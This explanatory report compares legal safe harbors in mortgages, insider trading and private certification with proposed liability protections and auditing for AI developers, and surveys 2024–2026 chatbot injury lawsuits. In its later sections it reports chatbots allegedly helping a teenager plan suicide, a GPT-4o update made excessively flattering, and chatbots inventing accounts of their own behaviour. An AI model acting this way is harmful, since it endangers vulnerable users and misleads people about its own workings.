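DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon measured the effect of the limit in *Regulating Household Leverage* (2020) by comparing jumbo loans with smaller, exempt ones. In 2014, lenders made less than half as many jumbo loans at a debt ratio of 44 percent as at 43 percent. Without the rule, the two numbers would have been about the same. Of the loans that would have been above the limit, lenders made about 20 percent at or just below it instead, and did not make 15 percent at all. Borrowers who stayed above the limit paid an extra 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points in interest.

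That extra interest is too small to explain the missing loans, so lenders must have refused many of them. According to the 2019 draft of the study, the average jumbo borrower above the line had a loan of $622,000 and a debt ratio of 45 percent. Even with no other debts, this borrower would have had to borrow about $28,000 less to qualify, almost ten times the reduction that the extra interest would normally cause.

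Lenders that relied on brokers and other third parties to collect borrowers' documents cut back most. The share of loans above the line that were arranged this way fell by about 30 percentage points. DeFusco and colleagues suggest that these lenders could not be sure someone else's paperwork would protect them in court.

Some borrowers may have met the limit without becoming safer. Adjustable-rate loans became more common just below the limit, because their debt ratios were calculated using an interest rate about a percentage point lower than the rate on a fixed loan. Borrowers with these loans bore the risk that rates would rise. Switching to adjustable-rate loans accounts for at most 12 percent of the missing fixed-rate loans.

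The limit also did little to prevent defaults. Among jumbo loans made before and during the crash, those with debt-to-income ratios above 43 percent performed no worse than those just below. DeFusco and colleagues estimate that applying the limit to the whole market would have cut the five-year default rate on loans from 2007 and 2008 by only about 0.2 percentage points; as many as 24 percent of the 2007 loans defaulted. They assume lenders would have reacted as they did in 2014.

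The other conditions for a qualified mortgage were better at targeting risky loans. According to the CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019), 50 to 60 percent of the mortgages made from 2005 to 2007 that went into foreclosure within two years had features that the rule restricts or excludes, such as undocumented income. But lenders had largely abandoned these features before the rule existed, so its main benefit may be to stop those features from coming back.

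The CFPB found a larger drop in lending than DeFusco and colleagues did. Among borrowers with debt-to-income ratios above 43 percent whose loans had no exemption, the rule displaced 63 to 70 percent of the home-purchase applications that nine large lenders would otherwise have approved. Some of those borrowers may have found loans elsewhere, which would explain part of the difference between the two estimates. Approvals fell at every level of income and credit score, and borrowers who still got loans were no less likely to fall behind on payments. The CFPB concluded that the lenders were probably avoiding lawsuits rather than screening out people who could not repay.

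The nine lenders were giving up $20 million to $26 million a year in profit to avoid lawsuits under the rule, yet DeFusco and colleagues reported in their 2019 draft that no borrower had sued.

The developer in the earlier examples responded to uncertainty about how courts would rule by changing how much it spent on care, but these lenders mostly stopped making the loans. If a safe harbor covered some uses of a model and left others to the courts, AI developers might similarly drop useful, low-risk products simply because no certificate covered them.

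Refinance loans were an exception. Lenders at first approved fewer of them above the line, but approvals gradually recovered after 2014. The CFPB's explanation is that someone who has been paying a mortgage has already shown some ability to repay. Lenders were more willing to face case-by-case review when they had good evidence to defend their decision.

### Conclusive protection or a presumption

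If lenders valued conclusive protection much more than a presumption, they should have tried to keep their prices just below the line between the two. Two Federal Reserve economists, Bhutta and Ringo (2015), looked for this in *Effects of the Ability to Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rules* by comparing applications made just before and just after January 10, 2014. At larger lenders, the share of loans priced above the line fell by less than 1 percentage point for refinancing and did not fall for home purchases.

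Small lenders reacted more clearly. For loans they kept on their own books, they had conclusive protection up to 3.5 percentage points above the benchmark. The number of loans they made dropped sharply at that threshold in 2014, but not in 2013. Some of them evidently cared about the difference between the two protections, although small lenders made only 7 percent of all loans.

The CFPB examined about 60,000 loans around the ordinary line of 1.5 points and found no cluster just below it. Loans above the line also kept a steady share of the market, under 4 percent for conventional purchases of site-built homes. The CFPB thought this was probably because the Federal Reserve had already, in 2008, required lenders to assess ability to repay on higher-priced loans, so lenders had faced that legal risk for years.

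Lenders therefore reacted much more to losing qualified status than to having a weaker form of it. This suggests that a presumption can keep much of a safe harbor's appeal to firms while still letting an injured person prove carelessness. The two reactions are hard to compare, though, because the debt limit applied to large loans and the price line to high-rate loans, which were rare in 2014, when lenders were cautious.

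The evidence from interest rates is also inconclusive. In a sample of loans that investors had bought through private securities, the CFPB found that, compared with conclusively protected loans, interest rates were 1.00 percentage point higher on qualified loans with only a presumption and 1.19 points higher on non-qualified loans. But only 165 loans had the presumption, and they received the weaker protection because their rates were high. Neither the CFPB nor Bhutta and Ringo measured whether lenders checked incomes more carefully when they had only a presumption, which would matter most to a legislature concerned with safety.

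### From a debt ratio to a price

The CFPB had expected a sizable market to develop in loans with debt-to-income ratios above 43 percent that relied on case-by-case review. Instead, lenders kept using the exemption for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy, partly because those loans were easier to sell and partly because the two companies gave better instructions. The CFPB's rules for calculating income and debt took up 11 pages and had not changed since 2013. The companies' guides covered the same subjects in 108 and 125 pages and were updated often, sometimes every month. Lenders wanted answers to difficult cases, such as how to count a self-employed borrower's income, that the CFPB's short, fixed rules did not provide.

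Relying on the companies' guides also let the companies decide who qualified. In July 2017, Fannie Mae relaxed its criteria for borrowers with high debts, and loans with a debt ratio above 45 percent rose from 6 percent of its purchases in June to 19 percent in December. Fannie Mae then tightened the criteria in March 2018. Both decisions changed which loans got legal protection, and neither Congress nor the CFPB had a part in them.

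In December 2020 the CFPB adopted a rule that replaced the 43 percent limit with a test based on the loan's price. The exemption ended in October 2022, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). A price can reflect many facts about a borrower that a debt ratio misses, and a lender that sets the price too low loses money if it keeps the loan. But when lenders generally underestimate risk, as in a housing boom, risky loans carry low prices and pass the test. A safe harbor for AI developers that can buy liability insurance below a set premium would have the same weakness, because it would depend on insurers judging the risk correctly.

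The boundary may move again, because an executive order of March 2026, published on GovInfo, told the CFPB to consider a broader safe harbor for loans that smaller banks keep on their own books. The CFPB asked for public comments in July, as Cooley's *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights* reports. The argument for a broader safe harbor is that a bank that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. An AI developer does not bear the loss in this way when its model harms strangers.

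### Executives who plan their trades

Executives often know important news about their company before investors do, and selling shares on the basis of that news is illegal. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives executives an affirmative defense if they trade under a plan made when they had no such information. For example, an executive might tell a broker in January to sell 5,000 shares on the first of every month. If she learns in May that an important product has failed, her June sale is still protected.

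Rule 10b5-1 plans became popular, and Sen reports that top managers made about 45 percent of their sales under them in 2006. Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that these sales tended to come after good company performance and before bad. If executives had been selling without inside knowledge, their shares should not have done systematically worse than the market afterward.

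An earlier draft of that study covered more than 100,000 plan trades by more than 3,000 executives. Mondaq's *Rule 10b5-1 Plans Under Scrutiny* reports that these trades beat the market by more than 6 percent over six months, compared with 1.9 percent for colleagues who traded without plans. The executives with legal protection apparently timed their sales better.

The rule set no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan and sell almost immediately. Executives could also set up several plans and cancel the ones that no longer suited them. Canceling carried little legal risk because, in the SEC's view, securities fraud required a trade. An executive who learned good news could therefore cancel a planned sale and keep the shares.

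By 2021, researchers were looking for warning signs in executives' trading plans. Larcker and colleagues found in January 2021 that many executives sold within 90 days of adopting a plan, according to *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025). Another warning sign was a plan that covered only one trade. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis in 2022 found that executives often adopted plans just before a quarter ended and sold before the company published its results. Those who sold within 60 days made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months.

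Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that executives generally traded less opportunistically under trading plans than outside them. A minority may still have exploited the rule by selling soon after adopting a plan, but the finding weakens the case for abolishing the defense altogether.

Courts could have done more to stop the abuse, since an affirmative defense lets them question whether a trading plan is genuine. They usually accepted plans as a sign of innocence, even when executives sold soon after adopting one. But in two cases, decided in 2015 and 2022, judges did not accept the plans as a sign of innocence, because the executives had sold soon after adopting them or had made unusually large sales.

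### Repair by adding conditions

In December 2022 the SEC kept the defense but made it harder to qualify for. Officers and directors now cannot trade under a new plan until at least 90 days after adopting it and two business days after the company files its financial report for that quarter. They must certify that they have no inside information, and they must act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts. The SEC also banned most overlapping plans, limited executives to one single-trade plan a year, and required companies to disclose when executives adopt or cancel plans.

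Kim and colleagues studied about 175,000 sales from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 percent before the change to 1.7 percent after it. Most of the early sales moved to between 90 and 120 days, just past the new threshold, much as borrowers had clustered just below 43 percent.

Executives' clustering of stock sales just after the waiting period does less harm than lenders' clustering of loans at the debt-to-income limit. After 90 days and a financial report, much of what an executive knew when adopting the plan has become public, so a sale on day 91 is safer than one on day 10. A jumbo loan with a debt-to-income ratio of 43 percent was no safer than one at 44 percent. Doing exactly what a safe harbor requires is a problem mainly when the requirement has little to do with the danger.

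Executives also became less likely to sell under a plan just before disappointing earnings, and share prices held up better after their sales. The change in prices could have come from investors trusting plan sales more, so Kim and colleagues also measured how much each sale moved the price on the day of the sale, before the public knew who was selling. That effect shrank too.

Critics had warned that executives would abandon the plans, but the share of all sales made under them fell only from 52.5 to 50.3 percent. Executives who used to sell quickly cut back more than others, mainly by making fewer plan sales rather than by selling more outside plans. Some continued to trade opportunistically outside plans, where the new conditions did not apply. Share prices also became somewhat less efficient at the companies most affected.

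Cancellation remains a weak point. Companies must now disclose it in their next quarterly or annual report, but share prices still tend to rise after executives cancel planned sales. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether this had become less common, because they had no complete record of earlier cancellations.

AI developers could misuse certification in similar ways. A developer might apply for a certificate just before its engineers confirm a suspected flaw, commission several audits and submit the best one, or abandon an audit that is going badly. Regulators could adapt the SEC's conditions to address this by requiring a signed statement that the developer knows of no undisclosed danger, banning parallel audits, and requiring prompt public notice of any abandoned audit.

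Such repairs depend on somebody noticing the misuse. Sixteen years passed between Jagolinzer's 2006 draft and the SEC's reform, even though researchers could compare executives' reported trades with daily share prices. No comparable public record links AI audits to later harm, so a legislature that expects to correct its safe harbor would have to require such a record from the start.

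## Can the bodies that grant protection be relied on?

A certifier would usually be responsible for noticing misuse of an AI safe harbor. In many proposals, the certifier is a private body that the developer chooses, pays, and can replace the next year. A certifier that refuses to certify too many developers therefore loses clients.

Immunity adds another problem, because a careless firm gains more from it than a careful one. Under the demanding courts in the earlier example, a developer that spends nothing on safety expects to pay $10 million in damages, and one that spends $3 million expects to pay $0.7 million. Suppose a certifier charges $1 million for a certificate that carries immunity, and barely inspects its clients. The careless developer saves $9 million by buying one. A developer that intends to keep spending $3 million on safety would lose $0.3 million, so it doesn't buy one.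 Economists call this adverse selection. A strict certifier avoids it, because a careless developer would have to do the safety work to pass, but it also loses business to lax certifiers.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 plants. A lottery placed about half of them under the new rules.

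Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool rather than from the plant. Other technicians later repeated the readings at some of the plants, without giving the auditor notice. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the technicians' also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They recorded only 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates (soot and dust); the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new one while still understating emissions under the old one. This suggests that the system, more than the auditors'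 character, caused the false reports.

The plants also cut their emissions in response, by about 0.21 standard deviations. That is a modest drop compared with how widely plants differ, and most of it came from the dirtiest ones. This result matters most for a safe harbor, because honest certificates are of little use unless firms act on them.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The back-checks would be the hardest to copy for AI. A second technician can check a chimney reading by taking another a few days later. But two competent teams could test the same AI model for dangerous abilities and honestly disagree, which gives a lenient auditor an excuse that the auditors in Gujarat did not have.

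### Seals, implants and bond ratings

Websites have bought privacy seals since the 1990s to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared sites carrying the seal of TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with other sites, using ratings from a service that tested for spam and harmful downloads. The service rated 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's sites untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of the rest. The ratings did not measure privacy practices directly, so some of those sites may have kept the promises behind the seal. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did better. A certifier can therefore reduce the risk of attracting untrustworthy sites, known as adverse selection, by setting stricter requirements.

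The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against TRUSTe in 2014. The company had told the public that it rechecked every client every year, but it skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It paid $200,000 to settle.

TRUSTe's ordinary seal gave a website no legal protection, but its program for children's sites did. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, a site that follows the guidelines of an FTC-approved program counts as complying with the federal rule. This is a true safe harbor in which private bodies grant the protection. The FTC approved its first programs in 2001 and removed one for the first time in August 2021. FTC staff had warned the operator, Aristotle International, that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and Aristotle withdrew. One removal in twenty years could mean that the programs were sound or that the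 FTC seldom looked closely. The second reading fits better with a 2017 case in which New York's attorney general reached a $100,000 settlement with TRUSTe over poor checks of children's sites for illegal tracking.

Breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) show how a certifier can fail without setting out to please its client. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified PIP's quality system from 1997. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which it hid, along with the relevant records, before the auditors' visits, which TÜV Rheinland announced in advance. That procedure could catch careless manufacturers but not dishonest ones. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time some 300,000 women had the implants. European law had not required surprise visits, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017.

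Credit ratings before 2008 are the closest parallel to certificates that carry immunity, because the law attached benefits to the rating itself. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and some funds could buy only those bonds. The banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose and paid the rating agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

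The agencies' defenders point out that investors with their own money at stake also misjudged the housing market. But the agencies' ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better than their mortgage ratings, although issuers paid for both. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds and none matters much to an agency's income, whereas a few banks brought in most of the mortgage deals. Frontier AI is like the mortgage business here, because only a handful of developers would buy certificates.

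### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose that private regulators compete for AI companies as clients. A government would set targets for outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that show they can meet them. Every AI company would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator. The regulators would invent their own tests and rules, while the government would check results and withdraw the licenses of regulators that missed the targets. Fathom, a US nonprofit, promotes a related idea in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*.

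The scheme avoids part of the adverse selection problem because a company cannot choose to go unsupervised, but it can still choose the most lenient supervisor. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

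Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge regulators by outcomes, so a lenient regulator would eventually lose its license. How soon depends on how often things go wrong. Within a year, the government could judge a regulator of customer-service chatbots by thousands of complaints, but it would have much less evidence about a regulator of frontier models. Suppose a private regulator oversees five releases a year, each with the accident probabilities from the earlier example. The chance of a year without an accident is 82 percent if all five developers spend the right amount on safety, and still 59 percent if none of them spends anything.

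*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models how the government should pay such regulators. In the model, AI companies choose whether to be safe or reckless, private regulators choose how much to invest in detecting recklessness, and both gradually copy the strategies that have earned the most. Paying regulators a bounty for each reckless company they catch works only temporarily, because once regulators become good at detection, companies behave safely and there is nobody left to catch. The regulators then lose their income and stop investing in detection, and recklessness returns.

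Bova and his co-authors recommend paying a regulator unless the government discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behavior it should have caught. A regulator then earns money even when its clients are safe, and still has a reason to keep checking them. The plan requires a government that can discover what regulators miss, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

### How closely would an AI auditor look?

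The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* points out that companies now choose who assesses their models. Many assessors are small organizations that could easily come to depend on one AI company's money, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

The most detailed plan for something better is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

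| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system from outside, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | Hidden systems and skilled fraud |
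| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, staff and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and PIP could probably have passed at either. Such an audit may be acceptable when it is only a source of information, but it is a poor basis for immunity, which attracts firms with something to hide. The third level was not feasible when they wrote, though they thought it might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. A legislature that grants immunity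 now would therefore have to rely on evidence that a dishonest developer could fake.

Their proposals on access would help even at the lower levels. An auditor should be able to widen its inquiry when it finds something odd, and to assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason. It should look at the whole company, since a developer with a well-controlled public product may be using a riskier system internally. A certificate should also lapse when the facts behind it change, for example when the developer loosens a filter or gives the model new tools. A safe harbor with that condition would be much less likely to protect a developer based on an outdated test.

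To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, people to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and at those companies, and standard contracts to make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They accept that paying auditors the same fee whatever the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. Yet they require payment from someone other than the company only at the third level of their plan. They discuss insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as alternatives, but endorse none because the evidence is limited. Several of the group work for organizations that assess AI and would gain from a larger market, although the plan's stricter rules would also bind them.

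Evaluators have begun to write such rules for themselves. In September 2026 more than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that says evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on their findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, for overlooking recent employment and pending job offers. The harder problem he raises is that an evaluator may be denied further access after writing a harsh report, which rules about shareholdings cannot prevent.

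The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, cares as much about what assessors examine as about who pays them. Its report *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) argued that assessors need the freedom to set the scope of their work and reach their own findings. In September 2026, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly built assessment system could overlook the main sources of risk and the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to be too narrow to have changed much. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18, partly because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software.

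An honest assessor with a wide remit may still get the answer wrong because an evaluation may not measure what the assessor intends, a problem that better pay for auditors does not solve. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that do this reliably remains notoriously difficult.

### California's registry

California enacted the first of these ideas in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which covers outside bodies that verify AI systems. From January 2029, auditors must register before carrying out any audit needed to comply with the state's AI laws, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

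To register, an auditor pays a fee and files a description of its services, its methods and the basis for any claim that they are accurate. It does not have to pass an exam, and the registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement. Auditors may not review their own work. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company during the past 12 months, had a significant part in the audited work. The people doing an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. This last rule only partly addresses Bak-Coleman's concern about job offers, because the final law lets auditors join the company the day after they finish. An earlier version of the bill made them wait 12 months.

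Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the registry still lets the company pick and pay its auditor, and under the act, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. Nobody has to repeat the auditor's tests. If someone reports misconduct, the state may investigate, and it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report them, which would help an investigator. But the audit report goes to the company, and outsiders who never see it are unlikely to complain.

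The state agency in charge can add professional standards by regulation and could use that power to require back-checks. More rules may follow even if it does not. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to place evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to define an adequate audit.

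### Suing the certifier, or taking away its license

Supporters of private certification reply that a certifier will be careful if it stands to lose enough by being careless. ForHumanity, a charity that audits AI systems, told NTIA that auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance".

On the earlier figures, a developer that takes no care causes $10 million in expected harm. Suppose its business is worth $1 million to the certifier, which would have to pay for any accident after a careless approval. A certifier with ample assets would refuse to approve the developer. A certifier with only $5 million would lose an average of $500,000 in liability, less than the business is worth, so it would profit by approving. In this example, liability deters only a certifier with more than $10 million to lose, and Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors typically have far less capital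 than developers. If the certificate also makes the developer immune, the injured person has nobody else to sue. As with developers, compulsory insurance would help only if the insurer could tell a careful certifier from a lax one.

Experience with holding certifiers liable is discouraging. Women with PIP breast implants sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, in several countries. Germany's highest civil court rejected one claim in 2017, and a French appeal court found the company negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. A penalty that late and uncertain would have little effect on how carefully an auditor works.

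Rating agencies reacted faster, but not as Congress had hoped. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to liability as experts when their ratings appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to let issuers print the ratings. Some bonds could not legally be sold without printed ratings, so the market for them stalled, and within days SEC officials agreed not to enforce the printing requirement. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that the agencies then gave company bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, without becoming more accurate. Brundage and colleagues expect a similar reaction from AI auditors, who might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that the auditor and developer are never both free of liability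 for the same harm.

Losing a license is a more promising threat, because it can ruin even a certifier with no assets. Suppose a certifier's clients are all equally valuable, and it will lose one unless it approves a bad system. If it has ten clients, it is better off refusing when the chance of being caught and losing its license is above one in ten, but if it has only two, that chance must be above one in two. Financial auditors in some countries must take precautions when a single client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit with so few frontier developers to serve.

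The threat also depends on someone finding the bad approvals. Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's permission to work, but that did not keep them honest while nobody repeated their readings. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected auditors' work since the Enron scandal. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors were more willing to report that a client might fail or had weak financial controls if their governments let the board inspect them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on assessing frontier AI for safety, so the body might hesitate to use that power because losing one firm could leave developers with nobody to audit them.

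Lawsuits against developers can also expose bad approvals, because an injured person's lawyers can obtain the audit file and show what the auditor overlooked. Full immunity may prevent these lawsuits, so a legislature that grants it needs to fund its own back-checks.

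## What has case-by-case review of AI harms done so far?

Congress has not created a safe harbor specifically for chatbot makers, so people who blame a chatbot for an injury sue under ordinary law, and a court reviews the facts. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers became models for later cases.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a television character. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, and Google. She alleged that the app's design made children dependent on it and that the company had not warned parents. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate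 Product Liability Claims*, the case settled before the court reached the merits, which left open whether the chatbot was a "product". The parties announced the settlement in January 2026 and kept the terms private.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims, as listed in MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use.

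### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In a product liability case, the person must prove a defect in the product instead of a breach.

A legal duty is hardest to prove when a user hurts somebody else. OpenAI faces suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is weaker against the families who sued over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell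 the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

The Tumbler Ridge suits could also discourage developers from monitoring conversations for signs of violence, which is a useful precaution. The families have a strong argument about what OpenAI knew because the company was doing this monitoring. If courts hold companies liable for what they notice but not for failing to look, a developer can reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. Courts can prevent this by treating a failure to monitor as careless in itself.

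The next obstacle is showing a defect. Google contends that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts agreed, some cases could still proceed as negligence claims, but the injured person would have to prove carelessness, which strict liability does not require. In California's litigation over social media and young users, the judge dismissed the product claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claims continue, according to a later *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024).

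A plaintiff usually has to describe a safer design to prove that a product's design is defective. That is hard with a language model, because nobody can point to the part that produced a particular sentence, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore concentrate on features that people can inspect, such as a chatbot's memory, humanlike manner and techniques for prolonging conversations. This focus also helps them avoid Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. But it puts legal pressure on visible features, and a company may improve those before it works on the model's underlying behavior.

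Variation also makes causation hard to prove. Suppose a chatbot's answers injure 50 users a year, and a better filter would have prevented 20 of those injuries. Each victim can show only a 40 percent chance that the filter would have helped. Civil courts require a chance above 50 percent, so all 50 claims fail, and the developer saves nothing in damages by installing the filter. If the filter would have prevented 30 injuries, each victim can show a 60 percent chance, and the developer owes damages for all 50, including the 20 that would have happened anyway. A small difference in how well a precaution works can therefore determine whether taking it reduces the developer's liability.

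A plaintiff can overcome this difficulty with chat logs, which record exactly what the chatbot told one person. The plaintiff must still show that those words caused what the person then did. With some exceptions, courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

Death and physical injury plainly count as damage in negligence law. Distress or financial loss alone is much less likely to count, so a chatbot could give thousands of people slightly harmful advice without any of them having a claim worth bringing.

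### What judges decided in 2026

On February 3, 2026, a California judge brought a group of suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', together before one court. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), eventually covered twelve suits. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers' request described eight cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Coordination lets families share the cost of expert witnesses and document requests, which makes suing a large company more affordable.

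The coordinated cases are moving slowly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July the judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last for years, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more. The original suits mainly concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT ten days after the coordination order, so any verdict will come after the public has lost access to the model there. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

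Other rulings have mostly decided whether a case may continue. In April a federal judge refused to halt a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. OpenAI wanted to pause the suit while a state case about her death went ahead, but the judge doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI must therefore defend two cases that share many facts.

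The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation because its Bard chatbot had allegedly accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He also alleged, based on what the chatbot had told him, that Google had built a bias against him into the model. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let the suit proceed. She declined to rule out, before any exchange of evidence, that the tool "can review and understand its own programming" (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Chatbots often invent explanations of their own behavior, so Bard's statements are weak evidence of bias. A developer may still have to pay for an exchange of evidence before a court will reject a claim based on such statements.

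Courts can also act fast when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her alleged stalker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. Her lawyer said this took less than one business day.

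Developers have learned from these rulings that judges will hear such cases. None of the rulings specifies how much testing, monitoring or age checking amounts to reasonable care for a chatbot, so developers still do not know what they must do to win.

### What the companies changed

Companies have nevertheless altered their products without waiting for verdicts. The timing of the main changes gives some idea of why.

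| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced new limits for minors and clearer notices that its characters are not people | The Garcia suit, the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families, three days earlier |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering | Public complaints from users |
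| August 2025 | Meta restricted its chatbots' talk of self-harm and romance with teenagers | A Reuters report on its internal rules |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls | The Raine suit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits, the inquiry and a new California law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply teenage protections | Seven more suits; the California law took effect |
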